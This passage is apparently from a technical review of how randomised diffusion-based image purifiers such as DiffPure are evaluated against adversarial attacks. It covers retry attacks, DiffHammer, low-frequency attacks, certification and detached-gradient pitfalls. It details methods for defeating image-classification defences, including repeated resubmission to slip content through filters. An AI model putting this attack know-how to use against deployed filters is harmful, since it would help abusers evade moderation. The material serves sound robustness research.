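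| Chance that one run fails | At least one of ten fails | Six or more of ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | Almost never |
| 20% | 89% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 99.4% | 17% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 63% |
| 80% | Almost always | 97% |

Ignoring ties, the last column gives the highest possible chance that a vote of ten goes wrong, because six wrong labels can be split among several classes. If ten runs on an image of a ship give four ships, three frogs and three deer, "ship" still wins.

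Two defences with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in worst-case and majority-vote accuracy. Suppose one defence has a 20% chance of failing on any given image in each run, while another always fails on a fifth of the images and never on the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 80%. Over ten runs, the first has a worst-case accuracy of 11% and a majority-vote accuracy of at least 99%, while the second has 80% on both.

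One run does not show how often a given image fails, so Kassis and colleagues call single-run tests statistically invalid. But over several hundred images the random variation largely averages out, and the single-run figure is an unbiased estimate of average accuracy, though noisier than one from many runs. In three trials on the same 60 images, Du and colleagues measured single-run accuracies for DiffPure between 48.33% and 58.33%. Averaging the classifier's scores over 50 runs narrowed the range to between 55.00% and 58.33%.

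Kassis and colleagues also reject average accuracy because, they argue, a few fragile images can dominate it. But in a test of S images, each contributes at most 1/S to the average, so a few cannot have much effect when the test is large. A better objection is that the average does not show whether failures are concentrated on a few images or spread thinly over many, and an attacker who can try again benefits when they are spread out.

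### Attackers who try again

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly until the classifier gets it wrong. They call the effect the nag factor, after children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The attacker needs no gradients at this stage and only has to see the label. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that the defence withstands M submissions is

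$$(1-p)^M .$$

A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so submitting the same image again gains nothing.

Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated attempts affect randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into separate votes. Accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts, even when each vote used 100 copies, as in the original defence. When every prediction used the same noise, accuracy stayed constant.

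DiffPure shows the same effect without an attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *DiffHammer* that DiffPure's average accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 90.98%, but that it classified only 76.56% of the images correctly in all ten runs. If every image had the same 9% failure rate, only about 39% would have been classified correctly every time, so the failures must be concentrated on a minority of images.

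An evaluator who wants to estimate the risk from retries needs at least as many runs as the attacker has attempts. Wang and colleagues give the example of laboratories with a face-recognition login that allows five attempts. If one run fails 20% of the time, the defence has a 33% chance of withstanding all five. A single-run test would pass the image 80% of the time. With ten runs, the evaluator can count how many ways of choosing five of them avoid every failure. If two of the ten failed, the estimate is

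$$\binom{8}{5}\Big/\binom{10}{5} = \frac{56}{252} \approx 22\% .$$

Other samples of ten runs would give higher or lower estimates, which average out to the true 33%. Wang and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimate exists when there are fewer runs than attempts. They also prove that the natural substitute, raising the observed success rate to the power M, tends to overestimate robustness.

### DiffHammer's selective attack

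Wang and colleagues also questioned EOT, which averages gradients over all purification runs. This works well if one perturbation can fool most of the runs, but if different runs have different weaknesses, their gradients may cancel out.

Suppose 60% of runs purify an attacked image of a ship into one close to being labelled a frog, and 40% into one close to being labelled a truck. At some pixel, the loss gradient is +0.5 in the first group and −0.8 in the second. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.02, so PGD lowers the pixel, which makes misclassification less likely in the larger group. An attacker who targeted only that group would raise the pixel and might cause misclassification in a majority of runs.

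DiffHammer tries to identify the largest set of runs that a single perturbation can fool, and attacks only that set.

1. Purify the current image ten times and classify the results. For each run, compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the purified image.
2. Look for one change that, added to all ten purified images, would make the classifier mislabel as many as possible. The attack estimates the effect from the gradients it already has, so the search needs no further network evaluations.
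3. Give each run a weight between 0 and 1, according to how likely this change is to fool the classifier.
4. Add up the weighted gradients.
5. Choose one representative run and backpropagate the combined gradient through that run's purification steps.
6. Mix the result with the gradient from the previous attack step, and update the image with an ordinary attack such as APGD.

The alternation between weighting the runs and improving the perturbation is an application of expectation maximisation, a standard statistical method for problems with hidden groups. Wang and colleagues call step 5 gradient grafting. Let $v_i$ be the gradient at the purified image in run i, $q_i$ its weight and $J_i$ the Jacobian of the whole run. The attack replaces all the Jacobians with that of the representative run, $\hat{J}$:

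$$\sum_{i} q_i J_i^{\top} v_i \;\approx\; \hat{J}^{\top} \sum_{i} q_i v_i .$$

The right-hand side needs one backward pass through the purifier, and the left-hand side needs ten. Grafting assumes that the runs transform small changes in similar ways, so it fits best when the runs differ mainly in which wrong class is nearest. The approximation weakened the attack only slightly. On DiffPure, backpropagating through every run would have lowered average accuracy by another 3.52 points and worst-case accuracy by 1.17, but computing the gradient would have taken about ten times as long. Leaving out the purifier's Jacobian, as BPDA with the identity does, raised average accuracy by 27.44 points.

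The ten runs in step 1 also test the image from the previous attack step. According to Wang and colleagues, this extra test adds almost no computation, because the attack needs those runs anyway. The algorithm returns the lowest robustness it measured at any step.

The evaluation of DiffHammer used 512 CIFAR-10 images, a WideResNet-70-16 classifier and a budget of 8/255. The defence was a version of DiffPure with 20 denoising steps, and the attack used a surrogate with ten. DiffHammer reduced average accuracy to 42.54% and worst-case accuracy to 22.66%, compared with 52.73% and 31.05% under PGD with EOT. DiffHammer came close to its final results within 20 attack steps, while average accuracy under PGD was still well above DiffHammer's after 150. The advantage was larger on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, where DiffHammer reduced average accuracy to 38.36%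 at a budget of 4/255, compared with 53.12% for the best of the other attacks.

These experiments show that the complete attack works better than the baselines, but they are weaker evidence that cancelling gradients are the reason. Wang and colleagues do report that gradients from the two groups of runs point in clearly different directions. They also prove that averaging can do worse than attacking a single group, but the theorem assumes that each group's loss has a single peak, and a real classifier's loss has many. They acknowledge that the causes of the conflict between runs are not fully understood.

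The difference between attacks almost disappeared when the classifier had been adversarially trained. One such classifier had 60.0% robust accuracy without a purifier. With DiffPure in front of it, average accuracy was between 51.75% and 53.65% under all four attacks, and worst-case accuracy was about 35%. The classifier was more robust without the purifier, as with several of the test-time defences from 2022. An attacker with ten attempts gained even more from the purifier's randomness.

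### Worst-case and majority-vote results for DiffPure

Kassis and colleagues repeated these attacks with their corrected gradient code, DiffGrad, on 256 images and the same type of classifier. They ran up to 100 attack steps, with ten purification runs for each gradient and ten for each test. The standard attack in the table is AutoAttack with the usual classification loss and exact gradients.

| Attack on DiffPure | Worst-case accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy |
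|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| Standard attack | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffAttack's loss | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer's method | 10.16% | 38.28% |

When the attack uses accurate gradients, robust accuracy more than doubles if the answer is decided by a majority vote over ten runs. Voting also raises clean accuracy slightly, from 89.06% to 91.02%. Under BPDA, the two measures differ by almost 40 points, which suggests that this weak attack causes occasional mistakes on many images, but too few to change the result of the vote.

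Kassis and colleagues argue that the small differences between the last three attacks are random variation and that DiffHammer's method has no real advantage. This is convincing for the majority vote, where the gap between 39.45% and 38.28% is three images out of 256. They also argue that worst-case accuracy is too noisy at such low levels to rank the attacks, but the gap there is seven points, or 18 images. If the two attacks were equally strong, even separate random samples of 256 images would show a gap this large only about one time in 50. The figures give some reason to think that DiffHammer's method makes DiffPure fail at least occasionally on more images. An attack that concentrates on a subset of runs could well do this without changing the majority vote more often.

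DiffHammer's selective attack does not have this advantage against GDMP, the guided purifier in the same comparison. The standard attack reduced worst-case accuracy to 7.03% and majority-vote accuracy to 16.80%, while the selective attack reduced them to 7.81% and 25.39%. If cancelling gradients were a serious obstacle for EOT in general, the selective attack should have beaten the standard one here too.

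Running the defence more times per image gives the attacker more chances in a worst-case test but makes a majority vote more stable. MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues tested it with 128 runs per image and gradients that included the guidance, worst-case accuracy was 2.73% and majority-vote accuracy was 25.78%.

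### Lucky failures and the average classifier

Du and colleagues instead treat a random defence as an approximation of one fixed classifier, whose scores are the average over infinitely many purification runs. They estimate those scores from 50 runs. The Langevin defence makes its predictions in the same way. This resembles a majority vote, except that a very confident run has more influence than a less confident one.

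In Du and colleagues' protocol, the attack saves the final image from PGD or the highest-loss image from APGD. The evaluator then purifies that image 50 more times with fresh random numbers and uses the averaged scores to classify it. On the Langevin purifier, this test took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for the attack, so evaluators can repeat it quickly or apply it to images from someone else's attack. Du and colleagues chose 50 runs by checking how clearly the true class's score differed from the highest score among the other classes over repeated trials.

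They object to recording success at the first mistake, because that mistake may be luck. In an example they plot, the loss is much lower at the first mistake than at later steps, when the image is more reliably misclassified. An attack that stops at the first mistake therefore saves a poor adversarial example and counts it as a success.

Kassis and colleagues' worst-case protocol is more open to this objection than their single-run test, because ten runs after every step give the attacker up to 1,000 chances in 100 steps. An image misclassified in only 0.2% of runs would have an 86% chance of counting as broken, but submitting the saved image ten times would have only a 2% chance of fooling the defence. The worst-case figure of 17.19% therefore overstates what ten submissions of one saved image would achieve, though it may be realistic for an attacker who submits every intermediate image.

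Luck can also affect the majority-vote figure if the evaluator repeats the vote after every attack step and stops at the first wrong result. If an image is misclassified in 20% of runs, a majority vote over ten runs is wrong only about once in 157 votes, but there is a 47% chance that at least one of 100 such votes is wrong. Retesting the saved images with fresh runs, as Du and colleagues do, would remove this effect from both measures.

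Whether averaging raises or lowers accuracy can depend on the budget. With DiffPure and the smaller WideResNet-28-10, increasing the number of runs from one to 50 lowered accuracy under PGD from 43.53% to 41.76% at the usual ℓ∞ budget, but raised it from 70.00% to 77.65% at the smaller budget of 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm.

### Which measure suits which deployment

The disagreement is partly about what the attacker can do and partly about which defence the operator runs. Wang et al. and Kassis et al. argue that occasional failures are dangerous because an attacker can try again. Kassis et al. mention spam, phishing and child sexual abuse material as cases where a filter may keep no record of earlier attempts. An attacker there can resubmit an image until it passes. With a failure rate of 1%, this takes 100 attempts on average, so even worst-case accuracy over ten runs overstates the protection. For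 a login that locks after five attempts, the relevant measure is worst-case accuracy over five fresh runs of the same image.

Average accuracy is a suitable measure when a system purifies each image once and the attacker gets one chance, as at a checkpoint where a failed attempt alerts a guard. It is also suitable when an attacker sends thousands of different images and cares only about the share that gets through.

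Majority-vote accuracy and Du and colleagues' average classifier suit an operator who runs the purifier many times before returning one label. If the operator runs it only once, a 50-run average measures a different defence from the one deployed. Counting an attack as successful when any single run fails is too strict for a service that votes. In their conference slides, Kassis and colleagues accept that worst-case tests understate robustness and single-run tests overstate it. They propose changing the defence so that it votes.

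Voting reduces the risk from retries but does not remove it. If a vote goes wrong with probability v, the chance that at least one of M votes goes wrong is

$$1-(1-v)^M .$$

For an image that fails in 20% of runs, a vote over ten runs goes wrong at most 0.6% of the time. The chance of at least one wrong vote rises to as much as 6% over ten attempts and 47% over 100. With a vote over 50 runs, the chance per attempt falls below one in 100,000. This takes 50 times the computation of a single run, and the defence was already about 190 times slower than its classifier.

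### A low-frequency attack on majority voting

Even a large vote gives no protection if the attacker can make most runs fail. Kassis and colleagues did this by dropping the ℓ∞ budget. They argue that the purifier's noise easily masks changes that push neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, as ordinary PGD perturbations often do. Smooth changes over many pixels should survive better, much as the two-pixel purifier in the Langevin example erased differences between pixels but preserved their sum.

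They adapted UnMarker, an attack designed to remove watermarks from images. It passes the image through a chain of filters, each of which replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere, but this attack learns separate weights for each pixel. It also adds a direct perturbation δ, which the filters then smooth. With K for all the filter weights and $F_K$ for the chain of filters, the attacker minimises

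$$\ell\big(F_K(x+\delta),y\big) + c\,\max\big\{\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x,\,F_K(x+\delta)\big)-0.05,\;0\big\}.$$

The first term falls as the defended classifier becomes less likely to give the true label. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing the internal features a neural network computes for them. The second term is zero while this distance is below 0.05 and otherwise pushes it back down. The attack discards any result that still exceeds the limit.

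On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy fell to 2.73% with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger one, even though each vote used 128 purification runs. On ImageNet, where each vote used eight runs, it fell to 0% for all three classifiers. GDMP's results were between 0% and 0.39%.

These figures are not comparable with the 39.45% under the standard attack, because the low-frequency attack does not limit how far any one colour value may change. Its images may therefore lie far outside the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The result shows that a vote does not protect DiffPure against perturbations that a different measure of similarity allows, but it does not lower the estimate of DiffPure's robustness within the ℓ∞ budget.

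The claim that people wouldn't notice the changes relies on LPIPS and its threshold. Kassis and colleagues took the threshold of 0.05 from earlier work and say it guarantees imperceptibility, but they did not run their own user study. Adversarial training didn't help against this attack either. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure kept 0.78% accuracy. This is unsurprising because such training usually prepares a classifier only for perturbations within a particular budget.

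### From a vote to a certificate

Every measure so far gives an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might succeed more often. Randomised smoothing can give a lower bound. The version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019 adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common class, or abstains if that class does not lead by enough.

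The guarantee comes from the overlap between noisy images. If an attacker moves an image by a distance r in the ℓ2 norm, and r is small compared with the noise level σ, then the noisy copies before and after the move have nearly the same distribution. The vote shares can therefore change only slightly, whatever the classifier does. If the true class wins a share q of all possible noisy copies, its share after the move is at least

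$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The true class keeps its majority as long as r is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$. With q at 99% and σ at 0.25, this certified radius is 0.58.

DiffPure also begins by adding Gaussian noise, so the same reasoning applies to a vote over its runs. Its noise level on CIFAR-10 is about 0.17. An evaluator can't observe q, the share of all possible runs that give the right label, and has to estimate it from a sample. If ten out of ten runs give the right label, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that q is at least 74%, which certifies a radius of 0.11. A thousand correct runs out of a thousand would certify about 0.47, but would take almost three hours if run one after another on a V100 graphics card. Both radii are far smaller than 1.7, the distance an image moves when every colour value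 changes by 8/255.

Kassis and colleagues exclude certified defences from their evaluation because the guarantees hold only for small ℓ2 perturbations and each image needs thousands of samples. More noise would enlarge the certified radius for the same vote share, but it would also destroy more of the image and make that share harder to reach. The certificate also applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, while any real prediction uses a finite sample and can occasionally be wrong.

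DiffSmooth, a certified defence built on a diffusion model, denoises in a single step to save time, then votes over noisy copies of the result. Wang and colleagues attacked the purified classifier inside it at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. DiffHammer left 63.18% average and 42.58% worst-case accuracy, slightly below the 66.04% and 46.29% under PGD. They attribute DiffHammer's smaller advantage over PGD here to the voting, which makes the runs agree more often. Their attack does not contradict DiffSmooth's certificate, which comes from a separate sampling procedure around that classifier and covers only the images and distances for which the vote is decisive.

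## Whether diffusion purification removes the perturbation or masks it with noise

DiffPure still classifies many images correctly under the best attacks within the usual perturbation budget. This is usually attributed to the purifier removing the perturbation by moving the image back among natural images. Experiments that give the attacker the purifier's random numbers only partly support this explanation. In one, robust accuracy fell from 47% to 17%, so much of the measured robustness depended on the attacker not knowing the noise.

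### The manifold explanation

Researchers often picture natural images as a manifold, a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. An attack pushes an image off this surface, and the purifier returns it. *NADD* (2026) explains diffusion purification in this way. Kassis and colleagues quote a formula by Xiao and colleagues that makes the idea precise. For an attacked image $x_a$ and a purified image $\hat{x}(0)$,

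$$\Pr(\hat{x}(0)\mid x_a) \;\propto\; p(\hat{x}(0))\,\exp\left\{-\frac{\alpha(t^*)\,\|\hat{x}(0)-x_a\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha(t^*))}\right\}.$$

The first factor, p, is how probable the output is as a natural image. The second is larger for outputs closer to the input. An adversarial image with very low probability under p should therefore be a very unlikely output.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the score network is perfect and the purifier starts denoising from the scaled input without adding noise. But DiffPure adds noise, which moves the centre of the second factor from $x_a$ to a random point about 9.4 away in the ℓ2 norm. This distance is more than five times the largest perturbation allowed on CIFAR-10.

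Even without that complication, the formula does not imply that the output will be the clean image. If the attacker uses the whole budget, the second factor is roughly e⁵⁰ times smaller for the clean image than for the attacked one. The clean image is the more likely output only if its p is more than e⁵⁰ times larger. This is possible because probabilities vary enormously in 3,072 dimensions, but it needs separate evidence. The formula also does not account for the image's class. *NADD* defines "purification error" as a noisy image from one cluster of natural images ending up in another, so purifying an image of a ship could produce a natural image of a frog.

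The claim that diffusion purification removes the perturbation can mean that each purified image is close to its own clean original, or only that purified images as a group resemble clean ones. *LoRID* (2024) has separate theorems for the two claims, including a lower bound on the error between individual clean and purified images.

### Distances to the clean image

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested both claims. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and purified them with a DDPM, using DiffPure's setting of 100 denoising steps. Purification increased the average ℓ2 distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to any colour value from 0.031 to 0.316. Visual similarity to the clean image, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. On ImageNet, the average ℓ2 distance rose from about 3.5 to 17.7.

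Random noise of the same maximum size gave almost the same result, with the distance rising from 1.00 to 3.60. The purifier evidently redraws fine detail whether or not anyone has attacked the image. This refutes the claim that it brings each image closer to the original, but it does not show that the perturbation survives, because a purifier could redraw every image slightly and still erase the whole perturbation.

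For the group comparison, Liu and Wei used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features computed by a neural network. Purification brought attacked images closer to clean ones by this measure, but a smaller distance did not reliably mean more robustness. In a version that skips the initial noise, increasing the number of denoising steps from 20 to 150 worsened the FID from 0.150 to 0.201. Yet robust accuracy, measured with the purifier's noise held fixed, rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

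### How much of a perturbation survives

A more informative test compares the purified attacked image with the purified clean image, using the same random numbers for both. Liu and Wei did this with random perturbations. The perturbed images' average distance from their centre was 1.00 before purification. Afterwards it was 0.24 with fixed noise and 3.28 with fresh noise for each run. The purifier's randomness contributed about 170 times as much variance to the output as the perturbations did.

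With the noise fixed, then, the purifier does remove most of a random perturbation. Liu and Wei measure this with the compression rate, the share of the perturbation's length that remains:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|g_\xi(x+\eta)-g_\xi(x)\|}{\|\eta\|},$$

where η is the perturbation and $g_\xi$ is the purifier with fixed noise ξ. A lower rate means stronger compression.

Nearly all the reduction in the difference between the clean and attacked images happens during denoising. If both images receive the same noise, the noising stage reduces the difference by at most 10%, because it only scales the images and adds the same values to each. Denoising brings them closer together because the score points towards probable images from all sides.

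Liu and Wei use a Gaussian distribution to illustrate which perturbations purification removes. If images vary along some direction with variance σ², a step of size h along the score multiplies a perturbation in that direction by 1 − h/σ². With h = 0.001, the factor is 0.999 where the variance is 1 and 0.9 where it is 0.01. After 100 steps, about 90% of the first perturbation remains, but only 0.003% of the second. Purification therefore shrinks a perturbation faster in directions where natural images vary less.

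The compression rate also predicts robustness fairly well. If 23% of a perturbation survives purification, a perturbation of up to 8/255 reaches the classifier as one of up to about 1.8/255 around the purified clean image. Liu and Wei measured how large a perturbation the classifier alone could withstand around each of these images, and used this to predict robust accuracy with fixed noise.

| Purifier, 100 denoising steps | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
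|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDPM without the initial noise | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Two of the three predictions are too high. One likely reason is that the compression rates come from random perturbations, while a gradient attack can search for directions that the purifier compresses less. The manifold explanation is therefore partly right about the direction of the effect, but for most images enough of the perturbation remains to cause a misclassification.

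### An attacker who knows the noise

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence's random noise. Their purifier was also a DDPM, in front of a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. They attacked 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with 20 PGD steps and gave the attacker different parts of the noise that the defence would use at test time.

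| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| The initial noise | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

The classifier had 0% robust accuracy without a purifier. In this test, about 17 points of robust accuracy therefore come from the purifier's fixed behaviour, and the other 30 come from the attacker not knowing the noise.

Revealing only the initial noise, which was supposed to wash out the perturbation, to the attacker made little difference to robustness. With DDIM, which adds no further noise during denoising, the same information removed almost all the robustness. Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers resist attacks mainly because some of their randomness remains unknown to the attacker. Fixing the seed reduced the robustness of contrastive reversal by only two points, but that defence also used an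 adversarially trained classifier.

Liu and Wei found an even wider gap on their DDPM. Robust accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD with varying noise, 59.3% with EOT over 15 runs, and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same fixed noise. On ImageNet, where they could run only BPDA, the figures were 63.7%, 59.0% and 29.5%. They attribute most of the robustness reported for such purifiers to gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients.

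But their varying-noise attacks were weak, which exaggerates the gap. Each of the 40 PGD steps was only a thirtieth of the budget, so a pixel could cross its allowed range only if successive gradients mostly agreed, which is much more likely when the noise is fixed. The perturbations from ordinary PGD had an average ℓ2 norm of 1.08, barely above the 1.00 of random noise and far below the 1.74 of a perturbation that uses the whole budget. Liu and colleagues used larger steps and reduced a similar purifier's accuracy to 41.02% with 200 steps and 20 runs per gradient. Compared with their 16.80% for known noise, this puts the effect of unknown noise nearer 24 points than 48, although a longer attack with known noise might lower the 16.80% too.

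Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the purifier on images containing both Gaussian noise and perturbations designed to mislead a classifier. To make each perturbation resemble the noise the network was originally trained on, they replaced its values with Gaussian ones in the same rank order. Robust accuracy under the 20-step attack rose from 47.27% to 51.46%. It also rose when the attacker knew the noise used during purification, which suggests that the purifier had become better at removing perturbations.

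The same fine-tuning raised DiffPure from 55.96% to 62.11%. Kassis and colleagues cite 62.11% as Liu and colleagues' result for DiffPure and compare it with their own 48.05%. For the unmodified DiffPure, Liu and colleagues measured 48.93% with 200 steps and 20 runs per gradient. The 14-point gap therefore comes from comparing different purifiers and attacks of different strength, and is little evidence of errors in Liu and colleagues' gradients.

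### The theorem in DiffBreak

Kassis and colleagues go further and argue that gradient attacks make the purifier itself produce adversarial images. They support this with a theorem.

1. The purifier returns natural images only if its score network gives the correct slope of the log-probability at every noise level.
2. The network's behaviour depends on the image it receives. The theorem expresses this by writing its parameters at time t as $\theta_x^t$, a function of the attacked image x.
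3. The attacker repeatedly changes x to lower the true class's average probability over N purification runs, and backpropagates through each run.
4. An average over purified images is also an average over complete denoising paths, because each path determines its final image.
5. If the functions are smooth enough, the gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients along the paths, and each of those passes through the score network.

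The theorem concludes that the attacker implicitly optimises the network's parameters to solve

$$\max_{\{\theta_x^t\}} \;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}(0)}\big[\Pr(\text{not } y \mid \hat{x}(0))\big],$$

where y is the true label and the average runs over the outputs of the purifier with those parameters.

Steps 4 and 5 are the standard justification for EOT with exact gradients. The problem is in step 2, because an attack changes only the images that pass through the network, never its weights. If the weights are treated as constants, all that remains is the chain rule, by which the gradient of the average loss passes through the denoising network. The maximum over parameters is also too strong a conclusion. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8/255 cannot produce every behaviour that different weights would produce, and PGD may not find the best perturbation available.

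Suppose a perfect purifier returned the same clean ship for every image within the budget. The attacker could still backpropagate through it, and steps 3 to 5 would still hold, but the gradient would be zero and every attack would fail. The theorem contains no budget and no lower bound on the attack's success, so it applies equally to this purifier and to DiffPure. It does show that attackers can use gradients to influence a purifier's output, but attacks on ADP had already used gradients through the purifier.

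The claim that DiffPure is vulnerable therefore depends on Kassis and colleagues' experiments. On ImageNet with a WideResNet-50-2, for example, their attack reduced majority-vote accuracy from 77.02% to 29.69%. Their conclusion that special attack losses are unnecessary also depends on experiments, because the theorem does not compare how well different losses work.

The experiments measure only how often the classifier mislabels purified images, so they do not establish that these images leave the natural distribution. A mislabelled image might be unnatural, it might be a natural image whose class has changed, or it might be a natural image of the original class that the classifier gets wrong, like the adversarial digits that Defense-GAN's generator could produce. Asking people to label the purified images would help to separate these cases.

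### Protection or an obstacle to evaluation

Averaging over more runs makes the attacker's gradient more accurate, but that may not be enough if different runs have different weaknesses. Liu and Wei found strong signs of such differences. Perturbations computed for two different fixed noises had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When a perturbation made for one noise was tested with another, accuracy was 77.4%, not far below the clean accuracy of 86%. EOT perturbations had a similarity of 0.17 to those computed for the noise used in the test. Liu and Wei describe EOT as a transfer attack because it targets the average of all runs, while the evaluator tests a single run.

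They model each fixed-noise defence as having an adversarial direction, and an attack succeeds once its perturbation reaches far enough along that direction. In this model, if the directions for different runs have an average similarity of 0.08, their average has a similarity of about √0.08, or 0.28, to each. EOT's 0.17 is below that, so a longer or better-averaged attack might work better. But 0.28 is far from 1, so an attacker who doesn't know the noise remains at a disadvantage. The estimate is rough because the similarities vary a lot between images.

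Liu and colleagues regard this disadvantage as real protection. In one experiment, they gave the attacker a list of 128 noise sets from which the noise would be drawn. A one-step attack averaged over all 128 sets raised the loss much less than an attack on a single known set. They take this as evidence that no single perturbation direction works for every noise set. But a one-step attack on 128 images is a limited test, and the majority-vote results show that for many images a single perturbation fools most runs.

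They advise designers to make the attacker's gradients more variable, for instance by adding more random steps to the denoising. In a preliminary test, this raised robust accuracy and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Some of the gain may only reflect a less accurate attack. Evaluators would need more runs per gradient to find out, and such attacks are already slow. Liu and colleagues' 200-step attack on 1,024 ImageNet images took about seven days on eight graphics cards.

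Liu and Wei, by contrast, count only the robustness that remains under fixed noise as genuine. But a white-box attacker does not know the random numbers, so raising the average loss with EOT is a sensible objective. Fresh random numbers also differ from a secret algorithm, because learning those used for one image does not help with the next. The randomness therefore protects against a single attempt, but retries weaken that protection. An operator could stop retries from helping by always using the same seed, but robust accuracy against an attacker who learned that seed would be only about 17% to 24%, judging by these experiments.

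Kassis and colleagues suggest that future purifiers could follow random dynamics that attackers cannot inspect. This would hide part of the defence's design as well as its random numbers, so it would not protect against a white-box attacker.

One way to test whether noise does more than hide the gradient is to average over many runs. With enough runs, the result hardly depends on any particular draw, as Liu and colleagues point out for randomised smoothing. EOT then attacks nearly the same classifier that the evaluator tests, so knowing the noise in advance would help the attacker little. When averaged this way, DiffPure kept 42.75% accuracy under Du and colleagues' attack, compared with 16.80% for Liu and colleagues' similar purifier with known noise. The two experiments used different models and attacks, and a stronger attack could lower either figure. Still, the gap suggests that averaging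 over the noise makes the classifier more robust than a single run with known noise, even when the randomness no longer hides much from the attacker.

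## Purifiers that take gradient steps on each input

Some purifiers, including SOAP, the Langevin purifier and several newer defences, clean an image by taking gradient steps that lower a score. To backpropagate through such a step, the attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which requires second derivatives. Standard software omits these unless the evaluator asks for them. If they are missing, the attack still runs without an error message but finds too few adversarial examples. In one case, restoring the missing derivatives reduced a defence's robust accuracy from 91.1% to 0%.

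### The derivative of a gradient step

Suppose the purifier lowers a function E by taking steps of size η:

$$u' = u - \eta \nabla E(u).$$

The Jacobian of this step is

$$J = \frac{\partial u'}{\partial u} = I - \eta \nabla^2 E(u),$$

where the Hessian ∇²E describes how the slope of E changes when the image changes. If the attacker's software treats ∇E(u) as a constant, the second term disappears and J becomes the identity matrix I. The attack then computes the same gradient as BPDA with the identity, although the evaluator believes that it backpropagates through the whole purifier.

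Treating the inner gradient as a constant can point the attacker in the wrong direction. Take a single pixel x, measured from mid-grey so that it can be negative, and let E(u) = 1.5u² with step size η = 0.5. The slope of E is 3u, so one step maps x to x − 1.5x = −0.5x. The true derivative is −0.5, but holding the inner gradient constant gives +1.

Suppose the pixel starts at 0, the budget is 0.3, and the classifier is wrong once the purified value exceeds 0.1. An attacker who uses +1 raises the pixel to 0.3, which the purifier turns into −0.15, further from the threshold. An attacker who uses −0.5 lowers the pixel to −0.3, which the purifier turns into 0.15. This exceeds the threshold, so the classifier is wrong.

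The sign is wrong here because the step overshoots the minimum of E, which happens when η times the curvature exceeds 1. With η = 0.1, the true derivative would be 0.7, so the identity would at least have the right sign. But in a whole image the curvature varies with direction, so the identity can mislead the attacker even with small steps, as it did with the Langevin purifier.

The attacker only needs the Hessian's product with the gradient v that arrives from the next step:

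$$\nabla^2 E(u)\,v = \nabla_u\big(\nabla E(u)^{\top} v\big), \qquad v \text{ held fixed}.$$

Software can compute the inner gradient, take its dot product with v, and differentiate the result. This takes more time than an ordinary backward pass, but gradient checkpointing still works.

### The default setting that detaches the gradient

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) traces the error to a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. Unless the `create_graph` option is turned on, PyTorch's gradient function returns the correct gradient values but no record of how they depend on the image. Purification works normally because it needs only the values, but an attack also needs the record, so the evaluator has to turn the option on. Averaging over more purification runs does not help, because each run is missing the same part of its derivative.

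Wesego and Rooshenas use the example of CLIPure, which purifies images using CLIP, a network that matches images to text. The reported robust accuracies of its two versions were 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Both fell to 0.0% when Wesego and Rooshenas kept the inner gradient connected. They were promoting a defence of their own, but this matters little for a result of 0%, because whether an adversarial example fools the defence is not a matter of judgement.

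An evaluator can detect a detached gradient without reading the code. The evaluator holds the purifier's random numbers fixed, changes the input slightly, and compares the change in the output with the change that the computed derivative predicts. In the single-pixel example, raising the input by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.005, but the detached derivative predicts a rise of 0.01.

### GDMP and the path through the guidance

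GDMP is a diffusion purifier from 2022 that compares the image with the original input at every denoising step and pulls it back towards that input. The guidance is meant to preserve the content of the picture, so that the purifier can add more noise. If D is the ordinary denoising step and d is a distance, the update is

$$x_{i-1} = D_i(x_i) - s\,\beta_i \nabla_{x_i} d(x_i, x) + \sqrt{\beta_i}\,z_i .$$

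Here x is the input, s sets the strength of the guidance, β sets the noise level and z is fresh noise. On CIFAR-10, d is the mean squared difference, and the defence purifies each image four times with 36 steps each time.

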